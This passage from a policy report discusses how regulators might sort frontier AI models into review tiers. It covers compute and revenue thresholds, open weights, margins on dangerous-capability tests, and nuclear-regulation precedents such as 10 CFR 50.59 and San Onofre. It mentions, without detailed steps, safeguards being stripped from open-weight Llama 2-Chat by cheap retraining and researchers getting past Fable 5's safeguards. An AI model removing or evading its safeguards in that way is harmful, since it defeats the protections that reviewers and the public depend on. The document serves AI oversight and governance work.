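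SB 1047 shows that the wording of a test can matter more than the number in it. The version that the California Senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or models that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much compute. The final version dropped the second test and required that the training compute also cost more than $100 million. At 2024 prices the change made no immediate difference, since any run that large would have cost more than $100 million. As prices fell, though, the final version would have covered fewer and fewer large models, and it would never have covered an efficient model trained with less compute. SB 53's revenue test similarly narrows the reach of its heaviest duties, which apply only to developers that meet both the compute and revenue tests. Lawmakers mainly worried about missing a dangerous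 model should join the tests with "or".

### Users and form of release

The European Commission may consider the number of users when it decides whether a model below the compute threshold belongs in the systemic-risk category. The Commission's *Recital 111* lists business and end users alongside the quality or size of the training data, the model's autonomy and the tools it can access. User numbers are easy to collect for a model that the developer hosts, but they don't exist before release, when a reviewer needs them. The reviewer could use a forecast instead, though it would come from the developer.

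Reach matters for some harms and hardly at all for others. A flaw that gives people bad medical advice does more damage as more people use the model, but a single malicious user could do great harm with a model that can design a biological weapon. Mythos 5 would have ranked among the least important models of 2026 by number of users. Reach is therefore a reasonable basis for adding checks to a widely used model, but a poor one for exempting a little-used model from tests of its most dangerous abilities.

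The form of release is more useful because the developer chooses it before launch. Developers of *open-weight* models publish the trained parameters for anyone to download. They can't withdraw the copies or block a misuse that someone discovers later. Users can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers did this to Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 of computing. The model is old, but the method depends only on having the weights. A reviewer should therefore give little credit for an open-weight model's safeguards and judge the model by what it can do without them.

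Current policy on open weights is inconsistent. The EU exempts open-source models from some documentation duties, but not if they pose systemic risk. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the US framework would not apply to open-weight models at all, citing three anonymous sources familiar with the policy.

They also noted that open models did not yet match the top American ones, which would explain why an exemption looks safe. A blanket exemption is still the wrong rule, because it would continue to excuse open models if they caught up, when nobody could recall them. A capability threshold would leave out weak open models without mentioning them, and would start to cover them if they caught up. One practical argument for the exemption is that a voluntary American framework has little influence over Chinese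 developers, who release many of the leading open models, so burdening only their American competitors might achieve nothing. But that is a concern about enforcement, and it doesn't make the models safer.

Tools and autonomy make a model more dangerous even when its raw capability stays the same. A model that can only answer questions may give an attacker useful advice, while the same model with a web browser and permission to run code may be able to carry out part of the attack. Toh and Jain propose a five-level scale, from systems that only respond to prompts to systems that can acquire resources, start other agents or change how they themselves are deployed. The two highest levels would push a model towards the strictest tier even if its raw capability didn't. Nobody has tested the scale, and a developer can move a model up it after release by connecting a new tool.

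### Product names

A regulator that gives full review to each company's flagship and the expedited track to everything cheaper could expedite models about as capable as the flagships. Names and prices are public and are usually a rough guide to ability, but two cases from autumn 2026 suggest they can mislead. Claude Opus 5.5 reportedly matched Fable 5.1, from the tier above it in Anthropic's range, on most work. GPT-6.1 Sol reportedly came close to GPT-6 Astra at about a fifth of the cost, though "Sol" had been the name of OpenAI's flagship as recently as June.

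These comparisons show that a cheaper label is no evidence of a large gap in capability, though they concern general work and so don't establish that the cheaper models were as dangerous. A low price can even add to the danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one attempt with an expensive model has a 12% chance of producing a working cyberattack, and one with a model at a fifth of the price has a 10% chance. For the cost of one attempt with the expensive model, an attacker could make five with the cheap one, and would have a 41% chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent.

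### A public screen, then capability tests

No single measure is both available early and accurate enough to decide how much review a model needs.

| Measure | When it is available | Cost | Main weakness | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Very low | Misses efficient, distilled and heavily post-trained models | EU AI Act, SB 53 |
| Dangerous capability | Late in training | High | Misses abilities that testers fail to bring out or don't test for | Executive Order 14409 (cyber only), EU AI Act |
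| Developer's size | Yearly | Very low | Can't separate one company's models | SB 53, SB 315 |
| Number of users | After release | Low for hosted models | Says little about harms that need only one user | EU AI Act, as one factor |
| Form of release | Before launch | Low | Says nothing about ability, and can change later | EU AI Act; reportedly the US framework |

A natural approach is to use an easy-to-apply public screen to decide which models to test, then capability tests to decide the tier. De Mooy, an AI governance consultant, argues for this kind of screen in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026). She accepts that security reviews before release are reasonable and that some of the testing should stay classified, but she thinks a developer should be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether its model will face review.

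De Mooy's precedent is export control. For decades the US government has published the encryption key lengths and hardware performance levels at which its rules apply, while keeping its assessment methods secret. For AI, the government would publish a compute threshold or a list of worrying abilities and keep the test questions classified. She wants compute screening combined with dangerous-capability tests, checks for important changes after training, and attention to how the developer releases the model and how widely people use it.

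The federal framework has the second stage but not the first, so the only screen is the developer's own decision to ask whether its model is covered. Large companies with regular contacts in Washington can probably guess when to ask, but smaller ones can't. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House largely left out open-source developers when it previewed the framework. If open-weight models are exempt, some of those developers have less need to know when to ask, but they would still have to learn of the exemption from the press.

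The export-control precedent is less encouraging than De Mooy suggests. In the 1990s, the US defined a supercomputer by the number of operations it could perform each second. Ordinary computers soon reached that speed, and the Clinton administration had to raise the figure repeatedly. Eventually the measure became obsolete, and the controls were ineffective at best for several years. A published AI screen would need similar updates, and it would show developers how to stay just below the threshold. A secret screen would go out of date just as quickly, but outsiders would be less likely to notice.

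A mistake at the first stage is usually worse than one at the second. In the earlier staffing illustration, the lighter review still had a 40% chance of catching a dangerous model, whereas a dangerous model that falls below the screen's threshold gets no test. The threshold should therefore be low enough to include many harmless models, provided that the next step takes few resources.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that lowering the screening threshold brings in forty extra models, two of them dangerous, and that each gets a short capability test taking five person-days. The test flags one of the dangerous models, which then gets a full review that takes 120 person-days and has a 90% chance of catching the danger. The other thirty-nine get no further review. This adds 320 person-days of work, or about $510,000 at the salary used before, and reduces the expected number of missed models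 from 2 to 1.1. False alarms would raise the cost, since each one would send a harmless model to full review.

Even a low compute threshold would miss some distilled models, so the screen needs other ways to catch them. The rules could require developers to submit any model that matches an already covered one on public benchmarks, whatever its compute. The regulator also needs the power to call in a model that no published test catches. The European Commission can do this under the AI Act, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. This power brings back some of the discretion that a public screen is meant to limit. As a safeguard, the Act lets a provider ask the Commission to reconsider.

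At the second stage, the greatest danger is a short test that covers too few kinds of harm or relies on weak elicitation. Under Toh and Jain's rule, a model belongs in the highest tier that any criterion indicates. This is a sensible precaution because it stops a good result in one area from cancelling a bad one in another, but each added criterion will push some harmless models into higher tiers. Test scores are also uncertain, so a regulator has to leave a margin for error when it sets the score that triggers full review.

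## Where to set the boundary

The clearest numerical model for a tier boundary comes from nuclear power. The NRC's *Regulatory Guide 1.174, Revision 3* (2018) explains how much risk a proposed change to a reactor may add. It covers changes that need the agency's approval. Because it is guidance, operators may use a different method if they can justify it.

### How the NRC measures a small increase in risk

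The guide relies on *probabilistic risk assessment*, which estimates how often a complex system will fail from the failure rates of its parts. Analysts start with an event that could begin an accident and work out what else would have to go wrong for it to end badly. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to the NRC's Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first to apply it on a large scale.

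In an example with invented numbers, a nuclear plant loses outside electricity once in fifty years on average. Each of its two backup generators fails to start 3% of the time, and in one case out of ten the operators can't restore power soon enough. If these failures are independent, this sequence will damage the reactor core an average of 1.8 times in a million years of operation (0.02 × 0.03 × 0.03 × 0.1).

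The frequencies of all such sequences add up to the plant's *core damage frequency*. A second measure, *large early release frequency*, counts only accidents in which radioactive material escapes before emergency measures can protect people nearby. The NRC uses core damage as a stand-in for the risk of fatal cancers and early release as a stand-in for the risk of prompt deaths. Its safety goals are to keep these risks to 0.1% of the other risks the public faces.

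The guide divides proposed changes into three regions.

| Increase in core damage frequency, per reactor per year | How the NRC treats the change |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in a million | Very small; eligible for approval without a calculation of the plant's total |
| 1 to 10 in a million | Eligible only if the plant's total is below 100 in a million |
| More than 10 in a million | Not normally considered |

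Each limit for large early releases is ten times lower, and a change must meet both sets of limits. Suppose the plant in the illustration wants to test its generators less often, which would raise each one's failure rate from 3% to 3.5%. The frequency of this sequence would rise from 1.8 to 2.45 in a million, an increase of 0.65, so the change would count as very small.

The limits in the table are less exact than they look. The guide describes the lines between regions as "intentionally blurry" because the estimates behind them are approximate. As a change's result approaches a line, NRC staff review it more closely and the operator has to supply more detail. A change far below the limit may need only a rough calculation of the worst case.

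The regions depend on the plant's existing risk as well as the size of the change. Under the guide, the operator should look for ways to reduce the plant's total risk if there are signs that it is well above 100 in a million, even if the proposed increase is very small. The accumulated effect of successive changes is also tracked. AI tiers based only on the size of a step would miss both existing risk and accumulated change. A rise from 10% to 25% on a test of dangerous ability is larger than a rise from 44% to 49%, but the second is much more worrying if the danger line is 50%.

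### Why a good number is not enough

A low estimate doesn't guarantee approval. The guide also requires *defence in depth*, several separate layers of protection. A plant should be built to avoid trouble, prevent core damage if trouble occurs, contain the radioactive material if the core is damaged, and protect the public if the material escapes. The operator must keep sufficient *safety margins* by meeting engineering codes and leaving room for errors in the analysis and data.

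A risk assessment omits whatever the analysts didn't think of. In the generator example, the calculation assumed that the two machines fail independently, but a bad batch of fuel could stop both. If that happened in one power loss out of 200, it would add 10 in a million to the core damage frequency, over five times the original figure. Real assessments include only the shared causes that are already known, and only some of those.

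The guide distinguishes uncertainty about the numbers in a risk model, about whether the model is right, and about what the analysis leaves out. Operators can calculate the effect of uncertain numbers fairly well, but the guide says the size of the uncertainty from omissions is difficult or impossible to determine. Defence in depth helps most with this last kind.

A reviewer of AI models should be similarly reluctant to accept a low test score in place of safeguards or monitoring. Fable 5's safeguards were one layer of protection, and the Amazon researchers got past them. A review based on defence in depth would have established before the launch what other protection would remain if someone did so.

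### Sorting a plant's equipment

The NRC also lets operators classify the equipment inside a plant by how much it matters to safety. This option, 10 CFR 50.69, dates from the NRC's *Risk-Informed Categorization and Treatment of Structures, Systems and Components* (2004). "Safety-related" is an older engineering label, and the newer analysis sometimes gives a different result. The current text, in eCFR's *Risk-informed categorization and treatment of structures, systems and components*, sets out four classes.

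| | Performs a safety-significant function | Performs only functions of low safety significance |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-related | Class 1: strict requirements remain | Class 3: many special requirements fall away |
| Not safety-related | Class 2: operator must monitor performance | Class 4: many special requirements fall away |

Class 3 is the closest to an expedited track. The operator no longer has to follow certain rules on quality assurance, testing and event reporting for this equipment. It must still inspect and test the equipment periodically, fix problems promptly and have reasonable confidence that the equipment would work in an accident. Class 2 equipment, by contrast, gets more attention than before because the older label did not cover it.

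The NRC approves the operator's procedure for classifying systems, and the operator then applies it. The panel that classifies the systems must have experts in at least five fields, including risk assessment and plant operation. It has to classify whole systems, so an operator can't pick out individual parts for lighter treatment. The operator must review the classification at least once every two refuelling outages.

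An AI regulator could copy much of this by approving a developer's sorting procedure and checking a sample of the results. That would save reviewers a lot of time. But the nuclear procedure depends on a risk assessment that other experts have reviewed against a standard the NRC endorses, and AI has no such standard.

The NRC's own graded approach is also unfinished. In 2026 the agency wrote that it had some pieces of a graded approach to natural hazards at reactor sites, but no comprehensive one. Its wider proposal, in *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), would sort possible accidents by how often the events that start them occur. Some would get the traditional conservative analysis, some a more realistic one, and some no regulatory treatment. Analysts using the realistic method would still have to look for "cliff-edge effects", where a slightly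 worse condition leads to a far worse outcome. As of August 2026, the agency expected to publish the final rule that December.

### What AI lacks

Reactor analysts know roughly how often pumps and generators fail because similar machines have run for decades, but AI reviewers have no comparable record. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop of 22 experts, note that incident databases often omit the tools an attacker used, so it's hard to tell how much AI contributed. This will probably get harder as attackers adopt AI for routine work, because there will be fewer attacks without it to compare. Estimates of the damage also vary widely between sources. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that no relevant historical data exist for loss of control over a model.

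There is also no validated risk model for AI. Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail because its design is fixed, but a general-purpose AI model can do many things in many settings, and its workings are hard to inspect. Researchers haven't agreed on what kind of risk model to use, so two teams studying the same danger may produce results that can't be compared. Most existing risk models assume that their inputs are independent, which Jackson and colleagues think is rarely justified. For example, an AI system that is better at finding software flaws is probably also better at exploiting them. A risk model with ten inputs has 45 pairs that might be related.

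Finally, there is no agreed unit of harm. Core damage is a single kind of physical event, whereas AI could contribute to financial losses, deaths from a pathogen, or a loss of public trust. Ziosi and colleagues find little research on how to add such harms together. California's SB 53 partly provides a common unit. As Jackson and colleagues summarise it, the law counts a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute to an event that kills more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. This defines how bad an event must be, but not how likely it must be before a regulator should act.

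A regulator could sort AI models into tiers without a common unit for their dangers. The NRC doesn't add its two frequencies together, and under Toh and Jain's rule an AI regulator wouldn't have to add up a model's dangers, because the worst result in any one area would decide the tier. Some industries let a company accept more of one risk if it reduces another by at least as much. The NRC limits such trades, and Toh and Jain's rule would limit them for AI. For instance, a nuclear plant operator may not make a fairly common kind of accident more likely in exchange for better protection against rare earthquakes.

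### What researchers offer instead

Several proposals try to bring the rigor of nuclear risk assessment to AI without the data that nuclear assessors have. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) has assessors trace how a model's abilities could lead to harm, put each risk into a broad band, and record their assumptions, since a precise frequency would be unfounded. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) looks at precedents such as the FDA's, which combine the chance that a device malfunctions, the chance that this hurts a patient, and the number of patients exposed. The same calculation would work for AI if reviewers had equivalent figures.

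A more quantitative method, by Murray and others, starts with a specific kind of attack and estimates the damage it does without AI. Experts then judge how an AI model with given test scores would change the number of attacks, their chance of success and the damage from each. Researchers have built nine models of cyber risk this way.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals attempt a certain attack 100 times a year, succeed 5% of the time and cause $2 million of damage per success. The expected damage is $10 million a year. If a new AI model raises the attempts to 150 and the success rate to 8%, the expected damage rises by $14 million to $24 million. But experts may only be able to estimate that the new success rate will be between 5% and 15%, which puts the increase anywhere from $5 million to $35 million. That sevenfold range could easily straddle a tier boundary, since the NRC's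 whole middle region covers a tenfold range.

Jackson and colleagues also discuss using a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of causes in which each one changes the probability of the next. The network would estimate the chance that an AI-assisted cyber threat exceeds a set level of risk, and a high enough chance could trigger an audit or a pause. Unlike many simpler methods, it can account for defenders' protections. But it can't easily represent attackers and defenders who keep reacting to each other, and it too depends on experts' guesses where data are scarce.

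A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. The developer might argue that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that its safeguards would prevent harm, or that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. Safety cases are a poor tool for sorting models into tiers because they aren't meant to cover every risk or produce a probability. They would be more useful as part of the evidence a developer submits during full review.

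For now, the most practical boundary is a threshold score on a test of one dangerous ability. The score indicates what a model can do but not how likely anyone is to use it for harm, so setting the threshold is partly a judgement about how much danger to tolerate.

### A boundary with a margin

Suppose a regulator considers a model dangerous if it can complete 50% of a suite of hacking tasks. All the numbers in this example are invented. The regulator should begin full review at a lower score, because a model's measured score could understate its ability for two reasons.

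A model's test score can understate its ability for two reasons. The first is chance. The suite has a standard error of 5 percentage points, about what 100 independent pass-or-fail tasks would give. To be 95% sure of catching a model whose true score is 50%, the regulator has to allow a margin of 1.645 standard errors, or 8.2 points. The second reason is weak elicitation. Users may find better prompts and tools after release, and the regulator thinks these could add 10 points.

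Full review should therefore begin at about 32% (50 − 8.2 − 10 = 31.8). The regulator should subtract both allowances in full because it can't count on weak elicitation to offset errors due to chance. Chance can push a score either way, but weak elicitation always makes a model look less capable than it is.

Suppose developers submit sixty models a year. Six score about 55%, six about 45%, eight about 36%, ten about 28% and thirty about 20%. If later elicitation adds the full 10 points, a model that scored 45% has roughly an 84% chance of ending up above the danger line. One that scored 36% has a 21% chance, and one that scored 28% has less than a 1% chance.

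| Full review begins at | What the margin allows for | Full reviews a year | Dangerous models expected on the lighter track |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Nothing | 6 | 6.8 |
| 42% | Chance | 12 | 1.8 |
| 32% | Chance and later elicitation | 20 | 0.1 |

The full margin adds 14 full reviews to the six that a boundary at 50% would require. With the review times and salary from the earlier staffing illustration, those 14 reviews would take about seven more reviewers and cost $2.3 million a year. The narrower margin would save $1.3 million, but it would leave an additional 1.7 dangerous models on the lighter track. The lighter review would still catch some of these. At the earlier catch rates of 40% for lighter review and 90% for full review, nearly one additional dangerous model would get through each year.

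The wider band has a drawback for developers, since about six of the eight models scoring between 32% and 42% would turn out to be below the danger line. The regulator can shrink the band by improving the test. Using 400 tasks instead of 100 would reduce the allowance for chance from 8.2 points to 4.1. Stronger elicitation would reduce the other, larger allowance.

According to Ziosi and colleagues, the EU's Code of Practice requires developers who follow it to leave a margin of this sort. The margin must allow for weak elicitation, improvements after the assessment, and safeguards that fail. The 32% boundary doesn't allow for failed safeguards or for dangers that the test suite omits.

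A margin also can't correct a danger line that is in the wrong place. A model that succeeds in 32% of attempts has a 69% chance of at least one success in three independent tries. If attackers can retry easily and lose little when they fail, 50% may be too high for the danger line.

### What being near the line should trigger

Developers' own safety frameworks offer regulators little guidance on safety margins. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%. None reached 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" without a way to measure them. The scoring involved some subjective judgement, and the criteria follow an earlier framework that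 one of the scorers helped to write. But Ziosi and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view, finding that developers often omit safety margins.

They also found that developers use thresholds in different ways. Crossing one of Meta's can lead the company to stop development or withhold the model. Anthropic's and OpenAI's are more like a series of steps, each requiring stronger safeguards. A wide margin is easier to accept with steps, because a false alarm leads to extra protection, while under Meta's approach it could stop a harmless product.

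On a ladder, a developer can also use *precautionary classification*, treating a model as if it had crossed a threshold because tests can't rule this out. Anthropic did so in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards to keep it from helping with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI did much the same for biology two months later with ChatGPT agent, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold.

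This is a sensible default for models between 32% and 50% in the example. They would get full review and the stronger safeguards, and the developer wouldn't have to delay the launch to determine exactly how capable they were. The danger is that nobody bothers to find out once the safeguards are in place. Reviewers would then be less prepared to judge whether the next model had reached a higher threshold. A precautionary classification should therefore come with a requirement to keep testing.

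Further testing can also qualify a model in the band for the lighter track. Suppose a model scores 36% on the original suite. Reviewers retest it on 400 tasks with much stronger elicitation, and now think later improvements could add only four points. The boundary for the new test is about 42% (50 − 4.1 − 4). If the model scores 39% on the retest, it can go to the lighter track even though its score has risen.

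The NRC allows itself discretion near its approximate limits, but operators who approve their own changes must treat those limits as firm and send anything above them to the agency. AI developers that sort their own models into tiers should likewise treat 32% as a fixed boundary. The regulator could make exceptions in either direction if it gave written reasons that the developer could challenge.

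## Which changes to a reviewed model need new approval

A model's review tier depends on how it scored on the day of the test, but developers keep changing models after release. Reviewers would spend most of their time on trivial updates if every change led to another full review, but without any further review, a developer could get a harmless version approved and add dangerous abilities a month later. A regulator therefore needs a rule for which changes to examine again, and somebody has to apply it to each change.

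### Changes that need no new training

Many of the common changes to a model leave its parameters alone.

| Change | New training? | How it can raise risk |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | Yes | Adds abilities or makes the model less likely to refuse, often for a small part of the original compute |
| Distilled or smaller version | Usually | Costs less to run, and may lose some of the original's caution |
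| New system prompt (standing instructions that the developer puts ahead of every conversation) | No | Can tell the model to finish tasks without asking permission |
| New tools | No | Let the model carry out steps that it could previously only describe |
| Longer run-time budget | No | Gives the model more reasoning and more attempts at a hard problem |
| Weaker safeguards | No | Expose abilities the model already had |
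| Wider access | No | Gives the same abilities to more people, including less trustworthy ones |

Models from summer 2026 illustrate the last three. GPT-5.6 performed better with more time to reason, and Mythos 5 differed from Fable 5 in its safeguards and its users.

The effects of small changes like these can multiply. As an invented example, suppose people send a restricted model 10,000 dangerous requests a month and its filter blocks 99% of them, so 100 get through. Customers complain about false alarms, and the developer relaxes the filter until it blocks 97%, which lets 300 through. The developer then opens the model to the public, dangerous requests rise fivefold, and 1,500 get through, fifteen times the original number. The model's score on a capability test without its safeguards would be unchanged, so a rule based only on training or raw capability would miss the increase.

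### The nuclear rule on changes

In 1962 the Atomic Energy Commission, the predecessor of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), issued a rule on which changes to a nuclear plant need new approval. The current version, *Changes, tests, and experiments* (10 CFR 50.59), allows a plant's operator to alter the plant without asking the NRC first, unless the change affects certain licence terms or meets one of eight criteria. The operator itself judges whether either exception applies.

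The baseline is the plant's final safety analysis report, which describes the plant's design and the analyses behind its licence. The operator has to keep this report up to date. When it plans a change, it goes through these steps:

1. It checks whether the change would alter the technical specifications, which are the operating limits in its licence. If so, it needs a licence amendment.
2. It screens the change to see whether it affects the function of anything in the safety report, or an analysis showing that the function will work. Most changes go no further.
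3. It evaluates the remaining changes against the eight criteria in writing.
4. If a change meets any of the criteria, the operator applies for an amendment. The NRC publishes a notice, gives the public a chance to request a hearing, and reviews the change before deciding.
5. Otherwise the operator goes ahead. It keeps the written evaluation and sends the NRC a summary of such changes at least every 24 months. Inspectors check a sample every three years.

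Most of the criteria have a plausible equivalent for AI.

| A plant needs approval if the change would… | A possible equivalent for an AI model |
|---|---|
| Make a known type of accident more than minimally more frequent | Opening a restricted model to the public, so that more people attempt a known misuse |
| Make a malfunction of important equipment more than minimally more likely | Relaxing a filter so that it misses more dangerous requests |
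| Make the consequences of a known accident more than minimally worse | Extending the run-time budget, so that the same misuse does more damage |
| Make the consequences of a malfunction more than minimally worse | Removing a second filter that catches what the first one misses |
| Create the possibility of a new type of accident | Adding a tool with which the model could carry out an attack itself |
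| Create the possibility of a malfunction with a new result | Installing a filter that lets everything through when it crashes, where the old one blocked everything |
| Exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material | Accepting more successful jailbreaks than the review allowed |
| Depart from the safety report's method of evaluation | Replacing the reviewers' test with an easier one |

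The rule doesn't define "minimal". The limits on core damage frequency described earlier are for judging a change once it needs approval, so they don't define the term either.

The last criterion can apply even if the plant stays as safe as before. Without it, an operator could make a doubtful change look acceptable by switching to a more forgiving calculation. The operator may adjust part of a method if the results are conservative or essentially the same, but it can adopt a different method only if the NRC has approved it for the intended use. AI needs a similar restriction, because a developer that chooses its own test can influence how capable its model appears.

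A newer set of reactor rules, Part 53 of the Code of Federal Regulations, has a comparable list that also covers any decrease in defence in depth that is more than minimal. A similar rule for AI would apply to a developer that removed one of several safeguards on the grounds that the others still worked.

The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014) reports that operators average about 475 screenings and five written evaluations per reactor per year under 10 CFR 50.59. Only about one screened change in a hundred is therefore evaluated against the eight criteria, so a mistake in the screening matters more than the wording of the criteria.

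### San Onofre

The Inspector General was investigating San Onofre, a nuclear plant in southern California. Its Units 2 and 3 each had two steam generators, which are heat exchangers about 20 metres tall. Hot water from the reactor flows through thousands of thin tubes in each generator and boils the water around them. The tubes are one of the barriers that keep radioactive material inside the plant. The original generators were wearing out, and in 2004 the operator, Southern California Edison, chose Mitsubishi Heavy Industries to build four replacements. Edison expected the project to cost about $680 million.

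The replacements were the same height as the originals, but each had 9,727 tubes instead of 9,350, and a new design for the bars that hold the tubes steady. In 2006 Edison told the NRC that it would install the replacements under 10 CFR 50.59. Edison decided that only a few related changes to the technical specifications, such as the rules for inspecting and repairing tubes, needed an amendment. In its screening, it picked out three issues for written evaluation, all about methods of calculation. It marked the first seven criteria "N/A" and answered no to the eighth.

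In 2009, a three-person NRC team inspected this paperwork for Unit 2 as one of 35 items in a routine check. The inspector mainly responsible for it was on roughly his second such inspection and remembered spending two or three days on the file. The team found nothing wrong. Edison finished installing the new generators in Unit 2 in April 2010 and in Unit 3 in February 2011.

On 31 January 2012 a steam generator tube in Unit 3 began to leak, and Edison shut the reactor down. Edison estimated the dose to a member of the public at 0.00005 millirem, one two-millionth of the annual limit, according to *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation* (Dapas, Dean and Tracy, 2015). But inspections showed that more than a hundred tubes had been rubbing against each other. Eight of the tubes failed pressure tests, which meant they could have failed in some accidents.

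Mitsubishi Heavy Industries' *Root Cause Analysis Report for tube wear* attributes the damage to tubes vibrating within the plane of their U-shaped bends, which no one had seen before in steam generators of this type. The designers had guarded against vibration out of that plane, and industry guidance stated that this would prevent in-plane vibration too. Better manufacturing made the problem worse in Unit 3, because its parts were more uniform and the support bars therefore pressed on the tubes only about half as hard as in Unit 2. Each Unit 3 generator had about 160 tubes that had worn against each other, while Unit 2 had two in all, after running for twice as long.

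Edison proposed to restart Unit 2 at no more than 70% power for up to 150 days. In May 2013 an NRC licensing board ruled that the agency's process for deciding on a restart was a de facto licence amendment. Edison announced on 7 June that it would close both reactors permanently, and gave no reason in its letter to the NRC. The agency's commissioners later vacated the ruling because the closure had made it moot.

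### What investigators concluded about the screening

The Inspector General found "no assurance" that the 2009 inspectors had been right to accept the replacement without an amendment. Edison's screening had left out at least 14 changes to methods of evaluation in the safety report. The team that investigated the leak never recorded whether Edison had needed an amendment. NRC staff had also reviewed only five of 21 recent updates to plants' safety reports within the agency's 90-day limit.

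NRC managers took a more favourable view. They cited Edison for failing to verify the generators' design, a violation they rated as having low to moderate safety significance at Unit 3. They found only a minor violation of 10 CFR 50.59, because Edison had switched to a different computer program for its stress analysis without showing in writing that the NRC had approved it for that use. The follow-up inspectors decided that no amendment would have been necessary, because the agency had approved the program for similar uses at other plants. But the rule requires approval for the *intended* use, as the NRC Office of the Inspector General pointed out. AI reviewers will be similarly tempted to accept a developer's test results from a similar model in place of results from the model under review.

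Dapas and colleagues concluded that the rule was still adequate, even for large replacements, but promised better training and clearer guidance. They thought the screening had no bearing on the leak, because an operator can't screen for a design fault that nobody has recognised. NRC's *Revised Director's Decision Under 10 CFR 2.206* found in October 2015 that Edison had been right not to seek an amendment. That finding is firmer than the evidence supports, because NRC declined to do the further work that would have established conclusively whether the gaps in Edison's paperwork would have required one.

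### Would prior approval have helped?

A former deputy head of the NRC's regional office told the Inspector General that Edison should have asked for an amendment and that the agency wouldn't have approved the design. A former head of the NRC's reactor office replied, in effect, that the rule isn't meant to stop a company from buying bad equipment.

A review before installation would probably have missed the vibration, since the reviewers would have relied on the same industry guidance as the designers. But they might have noticed that Mitsubishi had used the wrong gap between tubes in its calculations and so underestimated how fast the steam and water would flow. Mitsubishi maintained that correct figures would not have revealed the danger, though it had an obvious interest in saying so.

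Of the 65 plants with steam generators, 53 have replaced them under the same rule, and the former head of the reactor office said the other replacements had caused no problem. One bad result among so many is a poor argument for making operators seek approval every time. It is better evidence that later checks can fail even when inspectors look in the right place. Two reactors produce over 2,800 screenings in three years at the average rate, and the 2009 team sampled only 15 changes that Edison had screened out. The team did select the steam generators but still missed the gaps. More time and more experienced inspectors would have helped more than a larger sample.

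The case also raises the question of whether designers reject changes to avoid needing new approval. The designers knew that the mixture around the tubes would contain more steam than in earlier designs, and considered ways to reduce it. According to Mitsubishi's report, they rejected each one, partly because the changes might have made the design harder to justify under 10 CFR 50.59. The Los Angeles Times' *Officials rejected some changes to crippled San Onofre generators* (2013) reported that Edison denied rejecting changes simply to avoid a license amendment, and that Mitsubishi said none of them would have had a large enough effect. In its own response, Southern California Edison (2013) added that Mitsubishi had advised it that the expected amount of steam was acceptable.

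Even if both companies are right about the outcome, the designers considered the review threshold. An AI developer might similarly choose a small patch over a thorough repair because the repair would count as a substantial change. A regulator can reduce this incentive by letting developers strengthen safeguards immediately and submit the evidence afterwards.

San Onofre also had instruments that detected the leak and operators who could shut the reactor down. A developer can similarly withdraw a model it hosts, so checking some changes after they are made may be acceptable. It can't recall open weights, so if a change involves releasing them, a regulator should examine it first.

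### Triggers already in use for AI

Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider, with a provider's legal duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the cutoff is 10²⁵ operations. If the company can't find out the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the EU's threshold instead, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk.

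The one-third compute test is easy to calculate, but it would miss most dangerous modifications. Researchers stripped the safeguards from Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200, using far less than a third of its training compute. Adding tools or weakening filters uses no training compute. The test also doesn't distinguish among a developer's own updates, because the guidelines treat further training by the original provider as part of the same model's life. It is a reasonable way to decide who is responsible for a heavily modified model, but a regulator shouldn't use it to decide which updates are safe.

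*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, covers many more kinds of change. Developers who sign the EU's Code agree to run light evaluations throughout a model's life, at trigger points they choose. They can define these by time, training compute, user access, run-time computation or the tools available to the model. A worrying result can lead to a full risk assessment, which may reuse any earlier work that still applies.

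The Code also requires a Model Report, in which the developer explains to the Commission's AI Office why the model's risks are acceptable. The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that explanation. Those grounds can include further training, new tools, more run-time computation, new uses, a serious incident, or better testing methods that cast doubt on the earlier results. When a deliberate change to the model requires an update, the developer must finish the update and the full risk assessment behind it before releasing the change.

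The Code has an advantage over the nuclear rule because it can apply even when the model hasn't changed, while the nuclear rule applies only when an operator plans a change. Fable 5 had not changed when the Amazon researchers got past its safeguards, but the earlier judgement about those safeguards was no longer reliable. The Code's weakness is that the developer decides what is material. The developer must then reassess and report, but doesn't need the Commission's approval.

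California's SB 53 leaves even more to developers. They must publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one, but the law doesn't define "substantially modified." Instead, large developers must explain in their own safety frameworks how they decide which modifications are substantial. Outsiders can then check whether a company followed its own test, but a company with a lenient test would have to report few of its modifications.

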